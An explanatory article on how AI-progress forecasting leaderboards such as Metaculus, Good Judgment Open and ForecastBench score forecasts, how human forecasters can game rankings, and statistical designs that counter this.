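# Forecasting leaderboards for AI progress: how rankings are gamed and how to design against it

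## What does a forecasting leaderboard measure?

A forecasting leaderboard ranks people or computer programs by how accurate their predictions turned out to be. A website posts a question with a definite answer and a deadline, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain score on a mathematics test by the end of the year. Forecasters enter a probability, say 20%, and can change it as news comes in. Once the answer is known, the site scores each forecaster's probabilities and adds the score to their record.

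Much of this practice goes back to a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of mostly geopolitical questions, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, whose most accurate members became known as superforecasters. Forecasting sites now ask about AI, and their rankings help readers decide whose forecasts to believe.

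### The platforms

Metaculus is a public site where anyone can forecast. For each question, it shows a community prediction that combines all its users' forecasts. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this prediction is a time-weighted median, and it usually beats most of the users who contribute to it because it is less noisy and updates more often.

Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning IARPA team. The RAND Forecasting Initiative was a similar site that began as Foretell at Georgetown University, became INFER at the University of Maryland and then moved to the RAND research institute. It has closed, but its archive preserves the standings, which are based on 298 scored questions and about 200,000 forecasts.

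Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets that use play money and real money, respectively. Users buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability and traders compete on profit.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems on forecasting. According to the research group Epoch AI, it compares them with superforecasters and the general public, using some questions from Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and others generated from databases. Researchers had earlier tested AI forecasters on fixed sets of questions that had already resolved, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). ForecastBench asks about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training.

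### One question from opening to ranking

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025), posted on 18 July 2025, asked forecasters what accuracy the first-prize winner would reach in that year's ARC Prize. The competition used ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that people could solve but AI systems mostly could not. Forecasters spread their probability across eight brackets, from under 10% to 85% or higher. The rules specified that a disqualified model's score would not count and that the closing date would move if the organisers postponed their deadline.

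Only 17 people took part, compared with an average of 154 on the site's older questions. Forecasting stopped in early November. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.0%, according to ARC Prize, so the bracket from 20% to 30% was correct. The crowd's final forecast gave that bracket a 54% probability, the one above it 28% and the one below it 13%.

The site then ranked the forecasters by relative Brier score, which is a forecaster's score minus the crowd's. Lower is better, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the crowd. The first-place forecaster scored −0.042 and the fifth-place forecaster −0.010, both thin margins. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) observed in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that good forecasters tend to score −0.05 or lower.

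Some questions are annulled and never count toward a ranking, so forecasters earn nothing for their work on them. For example, Metaculus asked for the top scores on four AI benchmarks before September 2026, then annulled the part about the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (Metaculus, *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*).

### From a probability to a score

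A yes/no question makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. Suppose one of the forecasters had forecast a 20% chance of Yes.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Here the score is (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. If an AI system had passed 85%, the score would have been (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The rule comes from weather forecasting (Honner, 2023, *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*). The original version, which IARPA used, adds the squared gaps for Yes and No. This doubles the score, so a Brier score from an older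 report may need halving before comparison with a newer one.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The answer was No, which the forecaster gave 80%, so the score is ln(0.80) = −0.22. If the answer had been Yes, the score would have been ln(0.20) = −1.61. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

Every log score is negative or zero, which users found confusing, so Metaculus rescales it. The Baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gave the actual outcome 100% scores 100. As of November 2023, Metaculus reported a median of +17 on yes/no questions.

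| Stated chance of Yes | Brier if No | Brier if Yes | Log if No | Log if Yes | Baseline if No | Baseline if Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 | +68 | −132 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 | +99 | −564 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident errors. The Brier score can never get worse than 1, while the log score has no lower limit (Metaculus creates one by restricting yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%). Suppose forecasters answer ten questions on whether some benchmark score will double within a year, and only one resolves Yes. A forecaster who said 10% every time averages 0.090 on the Brier score and −0.33 on the log score. An overconfident forecaster who said 1% every time does only slightly worse on the Brier score, at 0.098, but much worse on the log score, at −0.47.

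Forecasts also change while a question is open. Metaculus scores them at every moment during that time and averages the scores, so a forecast held for a month counts for more than one held for a day. Forecasters score zero for the time before their first forecast.

### Why a proper rule favours honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if stating your true belief gives you the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

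The Brier score passes. Let q be the true probability and p the report. With probability q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². Otherwise the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other term, (p − q)², is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p equals q. If the true chance is 30%, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 30% and 0.25 for a report of 10%. The same algebra holds when q is the forecaster's belief, which is the only probability available to them.

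The log score is also proper, but it penalizes misreporting more heavily. A forecaster who believes 30% but reports 10% worsens their expected score by 0.15, and reporting 1% worsens it by 0.78. Under the Brier score, reporting 1% worsens it by only 0.08.

This guarantee applies only to a forecaster who wants the best average score on a question they have already decided to answer, not to one who wants to finish first. It also doesn't make scores comparable across questions, because q(1 − q) varies. A forecaster who knows the exact probability still expects a score of 0.25 on a coin toss and only 0.0475 on an event with a 5% chance.

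### What a high rank brings

Some rewards are cash. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q2 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* reports that the makers of the top three bots in one contest for AI forecasters received $7,550, $4,563 and $3,270, and that 16 others shared $14,617. A single forecast can also count toward two rankings. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which includes AI questions, the forecasts standing on 17 January determine the contest ranks and the payouts from a $10,000 pool. Later updates count only toward Metaculus' own leaderboards.

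Metaculus also awards medals, with gold for the top 1%, according to its *Medals FAQ*. One medal table adds up Baseline scores, and another uses the peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question.

Rank can also lead to paid work. According to Good Judgment, top performers on Good Judgment Open can compete to become professional Superforecasters. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen put the threshold at the top 2% of forecasters, with more than 100 predictions. RAND had its own elite tier, the Pro Forecasters. In *Forecasting Like a Pro*, RAND interviewed one of them, Lennart Heim, who studied the computing power behind advanced AI, for advice on recruiting and training forecasters among its own staff.

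Rankings also carry weight in arguments about AI. When Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress in 2025, it vouched for some of them as serious forecasters and gave their ranks. Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third. Leaderboards also serve as evidence about AI itself. The statistician Nate Silver had guessed that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger offered the ForecastBench rankings as a way to settle the disagreement.

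### Two jobs for one table

A leaderboard has to encourage honest forecasts, because the community prediction is built from them and people may act on it. It also has to identify skilled forecasters, who are worth listening to on the next question. A design can do one of these and fail at the other.

With about three months of 2024 left, 12 of the top 20 people on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence* leaderboard had answered exactly one question. The user in third place had answered one, while the user in 16th had answered 19. All of them may have reported exactly what they believed, but the ranking would still be little help in finding a good AI forecaster.

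The opposite failure can occur in a contest with several hundred questions and a single prize. A skilled forecaster will probably win over that many questions. But anyone trailing near the end gains nothing from finishing fourth with sensible forecasts, so they have a reason to gamble, and the organiser collects worse probabilities.

Ranking forecasters against each other can also discourage them from sharing their reasoning. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize drew so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time after realising that it was better not to share. Nine of the ten leaders on Metaculus had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suspect that this incentive not to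 share explains the low rate. That is plausible, but writing comments also takes time, and they had no unranked forecasters for comparison.

### Climbing without better judgment

A person can climb a leaderboard that ranks by total score by answering hundreds of questions slightly better than chance. If the ranking uses average score, they can skip hard questions and answer easy ones, on which anyone who follows the news expects a Brier score near zero. Copying the community prediction earns a better score than most users' own forecasts do. In a short contest, a few people can reach the top by extremizing, which means reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe, and getting lucky. Someone with several accounts can enter a different forecast from each to improve the chance that one ranks first.

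People can pick up most of these habits without meaning to cheat, because they read their score as feedback on their thinking. Sempere and Lawsen found such a flaw in the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open used in 2021. When a question resolved early, the rule scored only the days it had been open, so each of those days counted far more than it would have if the question had run to its deadline. If only a Yes could resolve a question early, forecasters therefore scored better on average by giving a higher probability in the first weeks than they believed.

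Sempere and Lawsen looked at a question on whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probabilities were too high at the start, as one would expect from the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen did not think anyone had done this on purpose, and forecasters can drift into it just by repeating whatever scored well last time. One question is weak evidence, though, and the crowd may have expected him to leave. AI questions often have the same structure. For example, "Will a model reach this score before December?" can resolve Yes on any day, but No only at the deadline.

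## What happens when forecasters choose their own questions?

Forecasters on public sites choose which questions to answer, so when a site ranks them by average Brier score, they can improve their rank by avoiding uncertain questions. Suppose a careless forecaster answers only questions with a true chance of 2%, such as whether an unknown start-up will top a major AI benchmark this month, and says 10% every time. Their expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 + (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.026. A perfect forecaster who answers only questions with a true chance of 40%, and always says 40%, has an expected score of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, about nine times as high. Lower scores are better, so the perfect forecaster ranks far below the careless one.

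The perfect forecaster would beat the careless one on either set of questions. On the long shots, forecasting 2% gives an expected Brier score of 0.020, against 0.026 for the careless forecaster's usual 10% (lower is better). On the 40% questions, the perfect forecaster's expected score is 0.24, against 0.33 for the careless one. But they answer different questions, so the difference between their average scores comes almost entirely from how uncertain the events were.

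Sempere and Lawsen turned this into a rule for a forecaster who cares only about the average. If the current average is p(1 − p), with p below one half, the forecaster should skip any question with a true chance between p and 1 − p, because answering it will worsen the average in expectation, even for someone who knows the chance exactly. An average of 0.09 corresponds to p = 10%, so the forecaster should skip every question with a chance between 10% and 90%. Forecasts in a narrower band worsen the average however the question turns out. If the average is b², that band runs from b to 1 − b, which is 30% to 70% for an average of 0.09. A forecast of 35%, for example, can score no better than 0.35², or about 0.12.

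The rule also gets stricter as the forecaster's average score improves. At an average of 0.05, the forecaster should answer only questions with a probability below about 5% or above about 95%, and few questions about AI that anyone wants answered are that close to certain.

Tetlock advises would-be superforecasters to concentrate on questions where hard work is likely to improve their forecasts. That is sensible for one person with limited time, but Sempere and Lawsen argue that a ranking shouldn't reward it, since the people who need the answers can't swap their questions for easier ones. They suggest either requiring every forecaster to answer every question, or filling in the community median where a forecaster left a blank and averaging scores over the full set. With the median filled in, a forecaster who leaves a bad median uncorrected is scored on its error, but forecasters are no longer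 rewarded for answering first.

A closed contest with paid entrants can require them to answer every question, but public sites rely on volunteers. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), forecasters could skip any question they felt unable to judge, or quit one midway, after which the site stopped scoring them on it. Sites like this let people choose their questions and subtract other people's scores from theirs.

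### Good Judgment Open's accuracy score

Good Judgment Open ranks people by what it calls an accuracy score, or relative Brier score. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, wrote out the formula that Cultivate Labs, the company behind the site's software, used at the time. On each day that a forecaster has a forecast standing, the software takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the median Brier score of everyone with a forecast standing that day. It adds up the differences and divides by the number of days the question was open:

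accuracy score = (1/T) × sum over active days of (own Brier score − median Brier score)

T is that number of days, and days without a forecast add nothing. The site uses the original, doubled Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2.

Schuler and colleagues illustrate the formula with four people forecasting a two-day question that resolves Yes. Two people forecast 75% and two forecast 25%. In each pair, one person forecasts from the first day and the other only on the second. On the 0-to-1 scale, the daily Brier score is 0.0625 for a 75% forecast and 0.5625 for a 25% forecast, and the median is 0.3125 on both days. The better forecast, 75%, scores −0.25 if made on the first day and −0.125 if made on the second. The worse forecast, 25%, scores +0.25 if made on the first day and +0.125 if made on the second.

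Schuler and colleagues argue that the two bad forecasts are ranked in the wrong order. The early one was made with less information, so it should be penalized less. Their alternative, the Quality Score, assigns the worst possible score to every day without a forecast and weights errors more heavily as the question nears resolution. Forecasters would no longer gain by skipping hard questions, since even a 50% forecast would score better than none. But the ranking would largely reward whoever had time to answer everything.

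Subtracting the median score gives a skipped question the same score as a typical answer, zero. On a yes/no question with an odd number of forecasters, the median forecast scores exactly zero, because it always has the median Brier score. On questions with several brackets, like the one on the ARC Prize, the median forecast may not have the median score.

In a 2020 exchange with Sempere and Lawsen, a Cultivate Labs developer defended the design. He argued that forecasters have a reason to answer wherever they think they can improve the crowd's forecast, "which is exactly what we want." A forecaster who copies the crowd scores no better than one who doesn't answer. He added that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem for the company than the finer points of which questions they picked.

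Lawsen replied that a forecaster who correctly agrees with the crowd gets no points, despite usefully making it harder for a later bad forecast to shift the crowd's. He also worried about people who hear "I score well when I'm right and the crowd is wrong" and act on "I score well when I disagree with the crowd." Crowds are good enough that most people who think the crowd is badly wrong are badly wrong themselves. Sempere thought people would eventually learn this under a proper scoring rule, which seems right for those who stay long enough to see a few dozen results.

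Sempere's own objection concerns questions on which the crowd is slightly wrong. One question asked whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and a forecaster knows the chance is practically zero, correcting the crowd earns a relative score of only −0.0018 on the site's doubled scale, where lower is better. A good forecaster averages −0.05, so answering the question would worsen that average, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a great deal to people living below the dam. Sempere and Lawsen's general rule is to skip any question on which the expected relative score is worse than one's current average. The problem goes away if the site adds scores up instead of averaging them, though totals have other problems.

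AI questions produce the same tiny rewards. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, whose site ran on the same software, asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the general public in 2023. It didn't, and one forecaster earned −0.000163. About 300 such results would equal a single −0.05. The forecaster may have joined late or agreed with the crowd. Either way, someone looking for points had little reason to answer, and the same would be true of most questions that ask whether something dramatic will happen soon. On Foretold, an experimental forecasting platform, Sempere tried multiplying the score difference on questions he considered important. This makes small corrections worth entering, but someone has to decide which questions are important.

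### Why the accuracy score is not proper

T also causes the early-resolution flaw that Sempere and Lawsen illustrated with Thailand's prime minister, because T stops increasing on the day a question resolves. They proved that the flaw makes the score improper.

Their proof uses a question that has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves No after a year. The forecaster reports p for the first two weeks and 0% from then on. If the answer is Yes, those two weeks are the whole score, (1 − p)². If it is No, they are 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

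0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

The penalty for missing a Yes has a weight of 0.1, and the penalty for missing a No has a weight of only 0.0346, so the forecaster scores better by reporting a probability above the honest 10%. The expected penalty is lowest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.0346), or about 74%. Reporting 74% gives an expected penalty of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for reporting 10%.

More generally, if t is the true chance of an early Yes and f is the share of the question's full length that would have passed by then, the best report is t/(t + (1 − t)f). For a 1% chance of a Yes on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen give the best report as 99.86%, but they mistakenly used 1 where their formula needs 0.01. The correct answer is about 88%, which is still far above the true 1% chance.

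Dividing the score by the number of days the question was scheduled to stay open fixes this problem. Both terms in the example are then multiplied by 2/52, and the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does this by counting a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so forecasters who were right about a question that closed early are often puzzled by how few points they got. Subtracting the crowd's score does not help, because the crowd's part of the formula is the same whatever the forecaster reports.

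The defect affects which questions forecasters choose as well as the probabilities they report. A forecaster seeking points on a site with this rule would choose long-running questions that can resolve early only if the answer is Yes, enter a high probability on the first day, and lower it as the weeks pass.

Good Judgment already knew about the problem. It told Sempere and Lawsen that it had raised it with IARPA during the original tournament, where the other participants voted against a correction, and that the private platform used by its professional Superforecasters has a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has changed its scoring since 2021. The site still ranked people by relative Brier score on its 2025 ARC Prize question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative did the same in September 2024, and its explanation of scoring included no allowance for early resolution.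 But a corrected score could keep the old name, so neither fact settles whether the public site's scoring has changed.

The superforecasters emerged from a tournament with this flaw, but Sempere and Lawsen conclude that the superforecasters' team would have won anyway. They found distortions worth roughly 10 to 20% of the score in simple examples, while the team's combined forecasts were, by Good Judgment's account, 35 to 72% more accurate than those of any rival team. Their argument is persuasive about the team, but less so about whether the right individuals ranked highest within it.

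### Metaculus' Relative score

Metaculus tournaments used to compare each forecaster with the community prediction on a log scale. Metaculus (2022) defined the Relative score on a question that resolves Yes as

Relative score = ln(f/m)

where f is the forecaster's probability and m the community median. If the question resolves No, both are replaced by the probabilities given to No. Metaculus worked through a four-day question on whether Tokyo would hold the Olympics in 2021. One forecaster entered on the second day at 90% and stayed there while the median moved from 25% to 55%. The daily scores were 0, 1.28, 0.49 and 0.49, for an average of 0.57. The zero is for the day before the forecaster arrived, which Metaculus treated as though they had entered the median.

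The median is hard to beat. When Metaculus replaced the Relative score, it reported that most forecasters had negative scores and that many found this demoralizing. Most people would have scored better by not forecasting, so Metaculus multiplied each person's share of the prize money by their coverage, which meant that those who stayed out won nothing. The Relative score also created a problem for Metaculus, because any improvement in how it combined forecasts would have lowered everybody's score. It began to phase in the Peer score in late 2023 and credited Sempere with first suggesting the idea.

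### The Peer score

The Peer score replaces the median with the average of the other forecasters' log scores. With L for a forecaster's log score and n forecasters on a question,

Peer score = 100 × (own L − average L of the other n − 1 forecasters)

Higher is better. Take the FrontierMath question again, which resolved No, and imagine that only three people had answered it.

| Forecaster | Chance of Yes | Probability given to No | Log score | Average of the other two | Peer score |
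|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 95% | −0.051 | −0.458 | +40.7 |
| Bill | 20% | 80% | −0.223 | −0.372 | +14.9 |
| Carol | 50% | 50% | −0.693 | −0.137 | −55.6 |

The three scores sum to zero, as they must on any question. Each person's log score is added once, as their own, and subtracted n − 1 times with a weight of 1/(n − 1), as part of everyone else's comparison, so it cancels out.

Now let M be the mean log score of all n forecasters, including the one being scored. The other forecasters' log scores add up to nM − L, so their average is (nM − L)/(n − 1). Substituting this in,

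Peer score/100 = L − (nM − L)/(n − 1) = n/(n − 1) × (L − M)

The Peer score is therefore the gap from the mean log score, multiplied by a factor that is 1.5 with three people and 1.01 with a hundred. Ann's gap from the mean is 0.271, and 1.5 times that is 0.407, which matches the table.

If everyone answers every question and keeps a forecast standing throughout, n is the same on every question and M is the same for every forecaster. Each forecaster's total Peer score then comes from subtracting a number common to all from their total log score and multiplying the result by a constant. In such a contest, the Peer score ranks people exactly as the log score does, and its only advantage is that a positive number is easy to interpret.

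It also leaves the best report on any one question unchanged. The number that Metaculus subtracts depends only on other people. (Good Judgment Open's median includes the forecaster's own score, which could nudge it slightly on a question with very few entrants.)

According to figures Metaculus published in November 2023, the largest possible Peer score on a yes/no question is +691, for someone who gave 99.9% to the correct answer when everyone else gave it 0.1%. The average score has to be zero, but the median was +2 because a few confident errors pull the average below the median. A record slightly above zero is therefore typical and no sign of unusual skill.

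### When the Peer score changes a ranking

The Peer score ranks forecasters differently from the log score only when they answer different questions, which is the case it was designed for. In the earlier example, a careless forecaster says 10% on 2% events and a perfect forecaster answers questions about 40% events. If everyone else says 2% on the long shots and 60% on the uncertain questions, the careless forecaster expects a Peer score of −5.1 and the perfect one +8.1. The Peer score therefore correctly ranks the perfect forecaster higher, while the raw Brier average ranks the careless one higher.

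It also reduces the problem of the slightly wrong crowd. If everyone else says 3% and a forecaster says 0.1%, a No gives the forecaster +2.9, a little above the median score. That is still small, and one Yes would cancel more than a hundred such gains.

Metaculus said the Peer score compensates for question difficulty and is therefore a natural way to compare people who lack the time to answer the same questions. It does compensate in the example, because the other forecasters were sensible on the long shots and mistaken on the uncertain questions. If the reverse had been true, the careless forecaster would have come out ahead. Subtracting other people's scores removes the shared part of the difficulty, but makes the result depend on how good those people were.

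The table shows how much this matters on questions with a true chance of 40%. Each entry is the expected Peer score, assuming all opponents give the same forecast.

| Forecaster says | Opponents say 40% | Opponents say 60% | Opponents say 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (exactly right) | 0 | +8.1 | +38.2 |
| 50% (no idea) | −2.0 | +6.1 | +36.2 |

When scores are relative to other forecasters, someone who knows nothing about a question but competes against people forecasting 60% can score better than a perfect forecaster competing against other perfect forecasters. This could easily happen with questions about AI. A technical question about training runs may attract a dozen people who follow the field for a living, while one about whether a famous chatbot will pass some milestone attracts a much broader crowd. Specialists who stick to the technical question would look average because they are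 compared with each other.

Small groups of opponents also add noise. Suppose ten people answer a question that resolves Yes, nine of them saying 60% and one saying 1%. Each of the nine gets +45.5 because of one opponent's bad forecast, more than five times what perfect judgment earned against the whole field at 60% in the table. The older Relative score would have given the nine exactly zero, because one extreme forecast hardly moves a median.

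Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters could improve their relative scores by opening puppet accounts and entering bad forecasts on the questions they had answered themselves. Everyone else on those questions would benefit equally, so the trick works best on questions that few others have chosen. The ARC Prize question, which had 17 entrants, would have been a good target on a site that subtracts the mean.

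Atanasov (2023) observes in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* that researchers usually adjust for difficulty. Some of their statistical models try to estimate a question's difficulty and the opponents' skill at the same time.

### Entering only where the crowd looks weak

Because the Peer score is zero for anyone who skips a question, a forecaster who wants the highest total should enter only if they expect to beat the average of the people already there. If everyone did this, the site would empty, because someone on every question must score below zero, and once those people left, the next weakest would fall below zero. This doesn't happen because most people forecast for other reasons, overrate themselves, or just like the questions. But an ambitious minority can still search hundreds of open questions for the ones where they expect to face weaker forecasters.

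Forecasters who have stopped updating are the easiest to outscore. A forecast stays in force until its owner changes it, so an old question can hold many forecasts that their owners no longer believe. Suppose twenty people put 10% on a model passing some benchmark threshold and then forgot about the question. Months later the lab announces a score above the threshold, but the question can't resolve until an official leaderboard confirms it. If the answer is Yes, someone who enters at 97% gains at a rate of +227 while the other forecasts stay at 10%. If that lasts a tenth of the question's planned life, the score is about +23, earned by reading one announcement. Such alertness has some value to a site that wants up-to-date forecasts, but it is a different skill from judging in January what a lab will manage by December.

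When rankings use an average, though, joining a question late can lower a forecaster's score, which gives them a reason to skip it. Metaculus gave the example of someone with an average Peer score of +20 over 40 questions who joins another halfway through and performs at the same level. The first half counts as zero, so the question yields +10 and the average falls to 19.8. Metaculus acknowledged that people who care only about this ranking may avoid some questions, and suggested two remedies. One was to weight each question by the share of its duration for which the forecaster had an active forecast, which would keep the average at 20. The other was to let people make an irrevocable choice, before their first forecast, that a question won't count. That would bring in more forecasts, but it would also formally allow people to be ranked only on the questions they liked.

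To deal with stale questions, Metaculus suggested scoring only the forecast standing when the site reveals the community prediction, or when a tenth of the question's life has passed. Its spot score now uses the first method by default. Latecomers to an abandoned question earn no spot score, and forecasters can't check the community prediction first and enter only if it seems wrong. They can still guess who else will take part, and an obscure question that attracts a few beginners remains a good place to collect points.

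## How can forecasters who answered different questions be compared?

A Peer score depends partly on who else answered the question, so a fair comparison has to estimate how hard each question was and how good each opponent was. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that, among seven language models, 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores came from the question and only 0.5% from the model. Seven models are too few to determine the exact shares, but the gap between them is very large.

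### Estimating difficulty and skill together

Statisticians often use a two-way fixed effects model, which splits each score into three parts:

score of forecaster i on question j = aᵢ + gⱼ + noise

Here aᵢ is the forecaster's effect, which is the same on every question, and gⱼ is the question's effect, which is the same for every forecaster. With Brier scores, a lower aᵢ means a better forecaster and a higher gⱼ means a harder question. The method chooses aᵢ and gⱼ to minimize the sum of the squared noise terms.

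Suppose four people answer some of four questions about AI and get these Brier scores:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.04 | 0.09 | – | – | 0.065 |
| Eli | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.36 | – | 0.203 |
| Fay | – | – | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Gus | – | – | – | 0.36 | 0.360 |

Only the gaps between forecasters matter, so we can set Eli's effect to 0. When two people answer the same question, subtracting one score from the other cancels the question's effect. Dana beat Eli by 0.05 on question 1 and by 0.07 on question 2. The best fit is the average, so Dana's effect is −0.06. Fay beat Eli by 0.20 on question 3, so her effect is −0.20. Gus scored 0.11 worse than Fay on question 4, so his effect is −0.20 + 0.11 = −0.09.

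The question effects can be calculated from the forecasters' effects. Subtracting Dana's and Eli's effects from their scores on question 1 leaves 0.10 and 0.09, so the question's effect is the average, 0.095. The same step gives 0.155, 0.36 and 0.45 for the other questions, and the four effects average 0.265. Each person's adjusted score is their raw score minus the question's effect, plus 0.265. The adjusted scores are 0.065 for Fay, 0.175 for Gus, 0.205 for Dana and 0.265 for Eli.

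Gus has the worst raw average. He would also come last if the site compared each person only with their opponents, because he lost to his only opponent. The model ranks him second because that opponent was Fay, the best forecaster of the four. The Peer score does not adjust for the strength of opponents.

Dana and Gus never answered the same question, so they can only be compared through Eli and Fay. If Eli had skipped question 3, the four people would have split into two pairs with no question in common. Rating questions 3 and 4 as harder by 0.1 and Fay and Gus as better by 0.1 would then fit every score equally well, so we couldn't tell how the pairs compare, however much data we had within each pair. A question that only one person answered doesn't help either, because its estimated difficulty can be adjusted to fit whatever score that person got.

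Comparing forecasters through only a few shared questions is also risky. If Fay had scored 0.25 instead of 0.16 on question 3, Gus's effect would have gone from −0.09 to 0, and he would have dropped from second place to a tie for last without changing any of his forecasts. Over hundreds of shared questions, such chance differences mostly average out.

### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

ForecastBench asks new questions every two weeks, and new AI models join all the time. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues replaced its plain Brier scores with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives as

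adjusted Brier score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

Each ForecastBench round has 250 questions generated from databases and 250 from forecasting platforms and markets. The database questions ask, for example, whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a world record on a given date. ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of the database questions with two-way fixed effects, much as in the example above.

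For the market questions, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) confirmed this in *The Copier Line* from the benchmark's published code and data. Suppose the price is 80% and a model's forecast is 90%. If the answer is Yes, the price scores 0.04 and the model 0.01, so the model is 0.03 better. If the answer is No, the price scores 0.64 and the model 0.81, so the model is 0.17 worse. A forecast equal to the price scores zero before the benchmark adds the average difficulty back.

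Forecasters who answered different market questions can be compared by how well each did against the market price, even if no chain of shared forecasters links the questions. This is fair only if the prices are about equally accurate on all the questions. A price from a busy real-money market and one from a play-money market with a handful of traders are not equally hard to beat.

The Institute told Dominus that the current price is a reasonable standard for entrants on its main table, the tournament leaderboard, because they can use search and other tools. On a separate baseline table, which tests models without tools, the Institute uses fixed effects for market questions too.

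Entrants can't gain much by skipping questions, because ForecastBench requires 95% coverage for a model to appear on the table and fills in 50% for any missing forecast. The overall score is the unweighted average of the market and dataset scores. The superforecasters have 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question in their overall score.

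### The Institute's simulation

Simas Kučinskas, Houtan Bastani and Ezra Karger tested the adjustment in a technical report for the Institute, *ForecastBench: Updated Ranking Methodology*. They ran simulations in which the true ranking was known and checked how closely each scoring method recovered it. In some scenarios, the forecasters got questions on which the market's difficulty and the forecasters' difficulty were far apart, and in others the two were close. Dominus gives the results as rank correlations, where 1 means the method recovered the true order exactly and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one.

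| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
| Brier skill score (improvement on a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Raw Brier scores did worst by a wide margin, and subtracting other people's scores closed more than half of the gap between them and the full adjustment. Accounting for difficulty more carefully raised the result from 0.81 to 0.91. However, the same people designed the method and the simulation, and forecasters who choose questions for their own reasons can produce kinds of mismatch that the designers didn't think to include.

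### Questions that separate good forecasters from bad

The fixed effects model assumes that every question is equally informative about skill. School examiners dropped that assumption long ago, because a question that strong and weak students answer equally well doesn't help identify the strong ones. They use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how well results on it separate good performers from bad.

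Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted the method to forecasting. They take the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome and stretch it with a function called the probit, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 98% into 2. Then

stretched forecast = easiness of the question + discrimination × ability + noise

Ability has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an average forecaster gives 60% to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster one standard deviation better will typically give it 64% if the question's discrimination is 0.1, and 85% if it is 0.8.

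A question's easiness also changes as the deadline approaches, so a mistake made months ahead counts less against a forecaster than the same mistake made the day before. Schuler and colleagues had complained that Good Judgment Open's accuracy score did the opposite.

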